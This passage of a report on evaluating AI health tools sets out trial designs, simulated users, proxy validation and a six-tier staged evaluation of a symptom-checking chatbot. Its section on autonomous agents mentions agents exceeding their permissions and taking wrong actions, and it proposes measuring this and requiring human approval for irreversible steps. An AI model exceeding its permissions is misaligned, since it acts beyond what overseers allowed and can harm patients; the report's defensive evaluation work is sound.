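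These numbers can help identify a remedy. If the AI does harm at first but helps later, doctors may need training before they use it with patients. If the benefit fades, doctors may have begun to follow the AI blindly or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which, because either could produce the same numbers.

One design proposed for measuring all four effects randomly assigns some doctors to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. With monthly changes over a year, this creates 24 schedules. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinical officers, so each schedule would get about four of them, too few for precise estimates. To measure only the global effect, it is more efficient to give each doctor the AI for the whole trial or not at all. A third design randomises whether the doctor has the AI for each decision, which can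 bias the result because a doctor's experience with one patient may affect how she treats the next.

The design also assumes that the software stays the same. After an update, long-standing users may still have habits suited to the old version, while first-time users have no such habits. Part of the measured habituation effect would then come from the update.

### Simulated users

Replacing trial participants with language models would make trials fast enough to keep up with new model versions. The simulated patients in the Oxford study did far better than the human volunteers, but a better simulator might match real people more closely.

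Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether models could reproduce the results of an earlier experiment on reliance. In that experiment, 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, worded with more or less confidence, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The experiment measured how often people relied on the AI at each of three confidence levels in each of five subjects. The most accurate simulator missed these 15 rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, while guessing the overall human average every time would have missed by 27.2.

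Another simulator did worse on this measure, with an average error of 30.9 points, but it put the 15 rates in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). A developer could perhaps use it to choose which wording to test with people first, but not to estimate how many people will rely on the answer. The simulators also predicted differences between subjects poorly, and assuming no difference would have been more accurate. The models were fairly small and at least a year old, and the original study had only 50 people, so the result doesn't rule out better simulators.

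Larger comparisons have found other errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents also succeeded more often with simulators than with people, because of the excess cooperation and lack of frustration. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulators made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulators represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English worst. Because these errors go in both directions and vary between groups, no single correction can fix them.

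The best evidence for simulators comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), in which simulators with detailed profiles of a user's background and writing style rated AI assistants for maths tutoring and writing documents. Their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's. That may be good enough to screen out poor versions of an assistant before a trial, but people's ratings of a tutor don't measure how much they learn. Practitioners in the RAND interviews suggested using AI agents to find faults in an experiment before people take part, which seems a better use of the agents than replacing human participants.

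### Usage logs and ratings

Companies already have detailed records of what people do with their products. In the Medly trial, each additional question a student answered was associated with 0.18 more marks in the final test, and the estimated benefit grew when the analysis included only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. Motivation could produce the same dose-response pattern as a real benefit, because keen students answer more questions and would have scored higher than others even without Medly. Harrison and colleagues therefore treat the pattern only as a reason for further trials. A future trial could randomly encourage some students to practise more, which would separate the effect of practice from that of motivation.

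Logs are more useful for finding out where an AI product fails. They can show that students never opened a tutor or that clinicians closed an alert within a second, but not what the same people would have done without the AI.

Satisfaction ratings are also cheap to collect, and a low rating may indicate that a product is too annoying to use. But the Oxford study and the experiments on flattery showed that a high rating is weak evidence of benefit.

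### Validating a proxy against past trials

A proxy is a surrogate outcome, and the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats showed that a surrogate isn't necessarily good just because it predicts the outcome well. Some researchers want to use AI models that predict patients' outcomes as surrogates in trials, and *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns against assuming that accurate predictions make them good surrogates.

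Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, distinguishes four claims that people make for a proxy such as a benchmark score:

- An automatic grader agrees with human graders on individual answers.
- The score ranks different models in the same order as people do.
- Within one trial, the AI affects each user's outcome only through the proxy.
- Across many past trials, changes that raised the score more also improved the outcome more.

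Only the last claim justifies skipping a trial of a new version, and none of the others guarantees that it is true. To check it, a company needs data on how each of several past changes to its product affected both the score and the outcome.

Random error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, changes in the score truly explain 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome, but noisy measurements make it look like 24%. Because the size of the noise is known, researchers can correct for this. They also need to analyse different kinds of change separately. If model upgrades raise both the score and the outcome while small wording changes raise neither, the score will seem to predict success when the data are combined, even if researchers can't use it to tell a good upgrade from a bad one.

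Bias in the grader is harder to fix. Suppose a new version raises the share of correct answers by two percentage points, but an AI grader marks 90% of the old version's correct answers as correct and only 87% of the new one's. In Schultzberg's calculation, the improvement appears as a loss of 0.25 percentage points. Grading more answers makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. To detect it, people have to grade a sample of answers from both versions.

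Even a good proxy can settle only some decisions. In the same example, a company that accepts a 10% risk of error could use the score alone to launch 14% of its changes and reject 6%. It would have to test the other 80% with users. It would also have to keep testing a random sample of the changes it launches on the score alone, because without those trials it couldn't tell whether the proxy still works.

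Schultzberg tried the method on 183 experiments in which a website had tested different headlines. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The ratings were precise, but differences in them explained only about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks, because clarity had little influence on clicks. A headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points to justify a launch without a trial, but the scale had only 100 points.

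Other proxies have passed. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a check at Netflix on 200 past experiments, in which predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches based on the proxy would have been a mistake. *proxymate* (2026) reports six business uses of proxies. A proxy passed in four of them, sometimes after correction, and the researchers rejected every candidate in the other two.

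Online companies can validate proxies because they run many experiments. The four successful uses in *proxymate* cover about 7,500 experiments a year. In Schultzberg's simulations, a rule based on 100 past experiments still exceeded its error limit one time in five, and a rule based on 400 exceeded it 6% of the time. Health chatbots and AI tutors have had far fewer trials, with different users and outcomes, so nobody can yet validate a benchmark score this way as a proxy for their users' health or learning.

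## Designing a staged evaluation from first test to deployment

No benchmark score can yet replace measuring users' health, so anyone who wants to release a health chatbot needs evidence from several tiers. It makes sense to collect the cheap evidence first, because a week of automated tests can rule out a chatbot that often crashes or contradicts itself before anyone pays for a trial with thousands of people.

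Suppose a regional health service wants to put a chatbot on its website for people who are unsure whether they need care. About 500,000 people a year come to the site with symptoms. They currently read its web pages or phone a nurse.

### Drawing the ideal trial first

*Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation* (Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt, 2009) recommends designing the ideal long-term trial on paper, even if nobody will run it. Evaluators write down who would take part, what each group would use and which outcomes would count. They then draw the steps from test to outcome for both groups and mark every step where the groups could differ, because those are the steps that need evidence.

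In the ideal trial of the chatbot, one group would use it and the other would use the existing web pages and nurse line. The groups could differ in how fully people describe their symptoms, what advice they get, whether they follow it and how ill they are when they reach hospital. The hospital would treat a given patient the same way in either group, so nobody has to test its treatments again.

The health service should also fix its gates before it sees any results. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) advise clinicians and developers to agree on gates for each product according to its risks, instead of using universal cutoffs. When people use AI to check symptoms, the paper considers the main risk to be safety, because the AI may fail to point out a warning sign or may frighten people who are well. The gates in this table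 are invented, as are the costs.

| Tier and question | Comparison and study | Rough size and cost | Gate | Claim a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, reliable operation: does it run and give steady advice? | The same version against itself, in repeated runs at peak load | 200 scripted cases, 10 runs each; $5,000; 1 week | It answers 99.5% of messages and repeats its advice on urgency in 95% of runs | This version works as a service |
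| Two, answer accuracy: is the advice right? | Doctors' agreed answers, on cases where a script replies to the chatbot's questions | 400 urgent and 600 other cases; $50,000; 2 months | The whole interval is above 90% for sensitivity and above 75% for specificity | It gives correct advice on cases like these |
| Three, user judgement: do people judge urgency better? | The existing website, in a randomised experiment with acted-out cases | 800 people; $50,000; 2 months | More people choose the right level of care, and the interval excludes zero | It helps people judge how soon they need care |
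| Four, user decision: do people who need urgent care get it? | The existing website, in a randomised limited release with follow-up calls | 14,000 users; $300,000; 3 months | More people with urgent conditions get care within a day, and the interval excludes zero | It changes what people do |
| Five, user outcome: do fewer people come to harm? | The existing website, in a larger randomised release that uses hospital records | 29,000 users; $500,000; 4 months | Fewer serious harms within 30 days, and the interval excludes zero | It prevents harm |
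| Six, societal effect: is it worth the cost? | Costs and hospital visits in both groups | Data from tiers four and five; $50,000; 1 month | Emergency visits rise by no more than 10%, and each harm averted costs less than $20,000 | It is worth paying for in this region |

Most of the money for tier two goes to doctors. If three of them spend five minutes each on 1,000 cases, the total is 250 hours, or $37,500 at $150 an hour. A single doctor would be cheaper, but Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30 to 40% or more. The gate applies to the whole confidence interval because a small test can make a product look better than it is. A chatbot that is right in 19 of 20 urgent cases scores 95%, but the interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 380 right out of 400, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to about 92% to 97%.

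Tier three needs about 390 people per group to detect a rise in correct choices from 45% to 55%, based on the sample-size formula used for the medical trials. The Oxford study's 1,298 participants received less than £3,000 in total, so most of tier three's budget would go on staff.

For tier four, suppose one user in ten has an urgent condition and 30% of those people get prompt care without the chatbot. Detecting a rise to 40% with the chatbot takes about 350 urgent cases per group, or 7,000 users in all. If only half of them answer the follow-up call, the study needs 14,000. Enrolling more users doesn't remove the bias that arises if the sickest people are the least likely to answer.

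The size of the tier-five trial depends heavily on how much harm the chatbot prevents. In the earlier invented case, 14 of every 1,000 users came to serious harm without a chatbot. If the chatbot prevents 3.6 of those 14 harms, the trial needs about 14,600 people per group. If it prevents only 1.2, the trial needs about 144,000 per group. Evaluators can use the tier-four results to judge which figure is more realistic before committing to the trial.

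Tier six can stop a product that has passed every other tier. In the same case, the cautious version of the chatbot prevented the most harm but raised hospital visits from 120 to 263 per 1,000 users, so it would fail tier six by a wide margin.

### When the chatbot fails a gate

Suppose the chatbot passes tiers one and two, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 82%. In tier three, 47% of its users choose the right level of care, compared with 45% of people using the existing website. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval from −5 to 9, so the chatbot fails tier three.

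The developers read the conversations and find that in more than half of them, the chatbot gave advice before asking about other symptoms. It also usually put its recommendation at the end of a long reply. They change the chatbot to ask up to five questions first and to open its final reply with one recommended level of care.

The developers repeat tier two with the new version, because the extra questions may have changed the advice as well as the conversation. It scores 96% and 80% on a fresh set of cases and passes. They then repeat tier three with new volunteers. This time 57% choose the right level of care, compared with 45% of the control group, a gain of 12 points (interval 5 to 19).

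How far back through the tiers a product should go depends on what the developers changed. Moving it to different servers means repeating tier one, while a new page layout might need only tier three. If the product clearly succeeds at tier four but fails at tier five, the cause may be the hospital's treatment rather than the chatbot.

Repeated attempts also give a useless product more chances to pass. At tier three, a chatbot with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. After ten attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The health service should keep a record of every attempt and, if a product passes after many failures, ask for a second experiment to confirm the result. It should also use new cases each time, or the developers may end up tuning the chatbot to the test.

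### When a product can skip the upper tiers

In 2006, the researchers Lord, Irwig and Simes proposed a rule for deciding when evidence of a test's accuracy is enough. If a new test finds the same cases as an old one, and trials have shown that treating those cases works, the new test doesn't need an outcome trial of its own. It only needs some other advantage, such as being safer, being cheaper or giving fewer false alarms.

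The rule no longer applies when the new test finds extra cases, because these may be milder. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues) gives the example of blood clots in the lungs, where CT can detect milder disease than the older scan. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a dangerous clot but causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Among 100 patients with a 20% risk of a clot, the drug prevents 10 clots and causes 2 bleeds. If their risk is only 3%, it prevents 1.5 clots and still causes 2 bleeds.

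*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* sets two conditions for applying old trial results to the extra cases. These patients must be at high enough risk to need treatment, and the treatment must reduce their risk by a similar proportion. The paper discusses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for breast cancer, which finds tumours that other scans miss. These women often have more extensive surgery, but nobody is sure that the extra surgery improves their health. Some women with false alarms have a breast removed unnecessarily.

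Two tests can have equal sensitivity without finding the same cases. If a nurse and a chatbot each recognise 90 of 100 emergencies, they may have as few as 80 in common. *Comparative accuracy* therefore recommends testing both in comparable groups or, preferably, in the same patients.

Suppose the chatbot sends the same people to hospital as the nurse line does, at a lower cost. By the 2006 rule, the health service could skip tier five. It should still run tiers three and four, because the rule was made for tests whose results go to a doctor. People at home may follow a nurse's advice more often than a chatbot's, even if the advice is the same. Tier six could then be a simple cost comparison, which Boverhof and colleagues consider suitable when a system saves money without improving outcomes.

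If the chatbot also attracts people who would never have phoned a nurse, the rule covers only some of its users. These people may include men who ignore chest pain and people with a slight cold. The health service would need to know how ill they are before assuming that sending more of them to hospital does any good.

### Linked evidence

When no trial follows people from test to outcome, evaluators can combine separate studies of each step, an approach called linked evidence. One study might measure the chatbot's accuracy, another the share of people who follow its advice, and a third the benefit of prompt treatment. The earlier calculation from 95% accuracy to harms averted is a simple version of this, using invented numbers instead of study results.

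*Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* examined seven agencies with detailed guidance on tests, all of which prefer studies that follow patients through to their health outcomes. Four, including the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee, also use linked evidence, either as a written argument or as a mathematical model. Germany's agency may commission a new study instead. Linked evidence is particularly attractive for AI because, as *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* points out, a technology has often changed by the time a trial ends.

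Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*, conclude that the method is useful, provided evaluators work out step by step which evidence they need. But the result can be much less certain than any of the studies behind it. If four percentages are multiplied together and each could be a tenth too high or too low, the final figure could be from 34% too low to 46% too high. If the errors are independent, a range of about a fifth either way is more realistic.

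The studies may also involve different people. The evidence on accuracy might come from healthy volunteers, while the evidence that treatment helps might come from hospital patients who were much sicker than the average website visitor. The American agency recommends grading the strength of each link separately but notes that methods for doing so are lacking.

A chain can miss effects that don't pass through its steps. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* describes a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident without changing their treatment plans. A chain that ran only through treatment would predict no benefit, but researchers have reported slightly better outcomes in patients who had scans and attributed the difference to reassurance.

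None of the seven agencies explains what to do when linked evidence and a trial disagree, although the Australian committee expects reviewers to have both in most cases. A sensible first step is to check whether they really conflict. In Kenya, the randomised trial was too small to confirm or exclude the small benefit that the linked evidence predicted from fewer treatment errors. If a large trial excludes the linked estimate, the trial is the better guide for people like its participants, and one of the links is probably wrong.

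### Replacing one model version with another

Repeating all six tiers for every update would take longer than most models stay on sale. If the old version has passed them, evaluators mainly need to show that the new one gives the same people advice that is at least as good, and that people respond to it in the same way.

Higher sensitivity alone does not show that an update is more accurate. Suppose the old version has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, while the new one has 97% and 70%. The new version may be no better at identifying who needs hospital care and may simply send more people to hospital. Guidance for advisers to Medicare, published by CMS, the agency that runs the programme, counts a test as more accurate only if it is better on one of the two measures and at least as good on the other. The same rule would be a reasonable requirement for updates.

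If both versions run on the same cases, doctors need to review only the cases where the versions disagree, which might be 30 out of 1,000. If the doctors favour the new version in 20 of those and the old version in 10, the result is encouraging but weak, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

A trial can use the same shortcut by randomising only patients for whom two tests disagree, the design covered in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*. If two versions disagree about 5% of people, the average effect of the advice is 20 times as large among them as among everyone. The trial then needs to randomise only about 1/400 as many people, although it has to screen 20 people to find each one. Like the reuse of old trial data, this works better for software that reads scans than for chatbots, because two versions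 of a chatbot never have quite the same conversation.

If the new version asks different questions or writes much longer replies, the health service should repeat tier three too. It should compare each update with the version that passed the outcome trial, not with the previous update. Otherwise, if it accepts a loss of up to 2 percentage points each time, five updates could lower accuracy by 10 points without any of them failing.

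### Agents that act without a person in between

In the medical tiers, a person reads the result and decides what to do. An AI agent might instead book an appointment itself, without anyone forming a judgement or making a decision first. Tiers two, three and four then merge into the single question of whether the agent does the right thing, while tiers one, five and six remain.

When an agent acts in the person's place, good advice is no longer lost because people ignore it. In the invented case, about 67 of the 100 people with urgent conditions received correct advice to go to hospital, but only 36 went. An agent could book hospital visits for all 67, but it would also act on its mistakes. Among the 900 other users, it would make about 32 needless bookings, while only 17 people would have acted on the same mistaken advice.

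If each correct booking gains 4 points and each needless one loses 1, the agent scores higher acting alone (67 × 4 − 32 = 236 points) than with users deciding (36 × 4 − 17 = 127). But if each wrong action loses 10 points and users would catch nine out of ten, letting 3 through, the total is 144 − 30 = 114 points with users deciding and 268 − 320 = −52 with the agent acting alone. So whether to remove the person depends on how much harm a wrong action does and how good people are at stopping it.

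Evaluators can measure both before the agent has any power to act. In a shadow trial, the agent runs alongside the normal service and records what it would have done, and doctors rate the consequences. In a second experiment, evaluators can ask people to approve or block the agent's proposed actions, some of them wrong, and count how many good and bad actions they block. If people approve nearly everything, requiring their approval offers little protection, and the evaluators should treat the agent as acting alone.

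Evaluators should measure an agent's performance on the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only 82% of the time, unless it corrects its own mistakes. Evaluators should also record how often the agent exceeds its permissions, whether it hands over to a person when it should, and how long people take to notice and undo its mistakes.

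Ruling out rare but serious errors takes a large sample. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks without one. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a prescription that a patient then takes, it would be reasonable to require a person's approval until that evidence exists.

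### Rival schemes for the same chatbot

Several other schemes start in different places. The four-stage framework by Mondal and Bhardwaj begins with a list of everyone affected and what they want. For the symptom chatbot, the list could include patients, relatives, nurses and emergency staff. In the later stages, evaluators choose measures for each goal, predict how the AI might change people's abilities, and track each group over time. In Mondal and Bhardwaj's invented example of a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers, senior engineers gain and junior ones lose, a difference that an average would hide.

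*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) also begins with the people affected, asking them about their concerns. Nurses might worry, for instance, that patients will stop phoning them. The scheme's six stages turn such concerns into measures, test them with large and varied groups, and continue after release. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a model's immediate output from its effects on everyday behaviour and its slower effects on organisations and society. They also recommend recruiting people who don't use AI, since it can affect them too. They acknowledge that this process is slower and more expensive than automated testing.

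Both schemes are more useful than the six tiers for deciding which outcomes matter, and for whom. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a product, because neither specifies a result that the product must reach.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* is much faster, but no real users take part. An AI judge scores conversations between models and simulated users on 809 measures of behaviour. The ten models tested showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. For physical health, the area closest to the symptom chatbot, the figures were 72.9% and 34.9%. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the judge. Developers could use a poor score as a reason to fix a chatbot early, but the benchmark belongs at tier two because even a good score is not direct evidence of a chatbot's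 impact on humans.

The scheme by Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, most closely resembles ordinary product development. It combines fixed questions, AI judges and expert reviewers during model development, during product development and after release. The AI judges can score conversations with simulated users who hold back details at first, which addresses one weakness of older benchmarks. Pilots with real users come late in product development, and the scheme treats tracking people's health as a long-term ideal. A chatbot could therefore pass every stage before release without evidence that it helps people more than the existing website.

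Drug trials usually start with a small group to check safety, continue with a few hundred patients to look for signs of benefit, and end with a large randomised trial. The six-tier evaluation would benefit from a similar supervised start. For example, nurses could read every chatbot reply to the first 50 users before it goes out. But developers would want to keep improving the chatbot between phases, whereas a drug stays the same.

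| Scheme | First step for the symptom chatbot | Real users | Users' health | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tiers | Repeated automated runs | From tier three | Tier five | At every tier |
| Mondal and Bhardwaj | List the people affected and their goals | Fourth stage | If chosen as a measure | None fixed |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Ask patients and staff about their concerns | Throughout | Possible in long-term studies | None fixed |
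| *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* | Simulated conversations | None | Not measured | None fixed |
| Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues | Tests of the base model | Pilots and after release | A long-term ideal | Set for each product phase |
| Drug-style phases | A small supervised group | Throughout | Main aim of the large trial | Set before the large trial |

The health service could combine them, using interviews with patients and staff to choose the outcomes, simulated conversations to catch obvious faults, and the tiers to decide what the chatbot must achieve before more people can use it.

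### What regulators and payers require

Regulators generally ask for less than tier five before they allow a medical product to be sold. Rodger and colleagues wrote in 2012 that diagnostic tests could get approval without a randomised trial. This still seems true of AI devices in the United States, since the 2026 audit described earlier could link very few authorised devices to registered trials.

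Section 515C of the American food and drug law, added in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Such a plan could include the criteria a new version must meet before it replaces the old one.

Agencies that advise on payment tend to ask for more. According to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, the Australian committee requires applicants to claim that a new test will make patients' health better, or at least no worse. It also lets them argue for the value of knowing a result, and it has guidance for AI. But its guidance doesn't explain how to show that a new test is no less accurate than an old one, as the maker of a cheaper chatbot would need to.

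Many chatbots avoid both sets of requirements. Medical device law applies to products intended for medical purposes, so a general-purpose assistant may fall outside it even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. And if the assistant is free, no health service has to decide whether to pay for it.

### Do outcome gates delay useful tools?

If the chatbot prevents 3.6 serious harms per 1,000 users, a year's delay would lead to 1,800 preventable serious harms among the region's 500,000 users. That is a strong argument against waiting for perfect evidence. But in the earlier case where most people would have gone to hospital without a chatbot, the chatbot caused 2.4 extra harms per 1,000 users, so releasing it to everyone would cause 1,200 extra harms a year.

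A limited release can reduce both risks. Once the chatbot has passed tiers one to three, the health service can offer it to a random half of visitors and keep the existing website for the rest. With about 9,600 visitors a week, the trial would enroll the 29,000 users needed for tier five in three weeks, and follow-up would end 30 days later. If the chatbot is harmful, about 35 people in the trial come to extra harm, compared with 1,200 over a year of full release. If it is helpful, the control group suffers about 53 harms that the chatbot would have prevented.

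Monitoring after release works only if the release has a control group. Mondal and Bhardwaj object that monitoring detects harm only after a product is in use, and may not show whether the model, its users or the local routine caused the harm. If everyone gets the chatbot on the same day, even a large rise in emergency admissions could be due to a bad flu season. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot solves that problem, and reading the conversations can help find the cause of any harm.

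A small benefit would still take longer to detect. If the chatbot averts only 1.2 harms per 1,000 users, the trial needs 288,000 people, or about 30 weeks of visitors. A single clinic could not recruit that many and would have to join with others or rely on linked evidence. Some effects take time to appear, however many people take part. To find out whether using the chatbot makes people worse at recognising an emergency on their own, the health service would have to keep a small control group without access for a year or more after everyone else has it.
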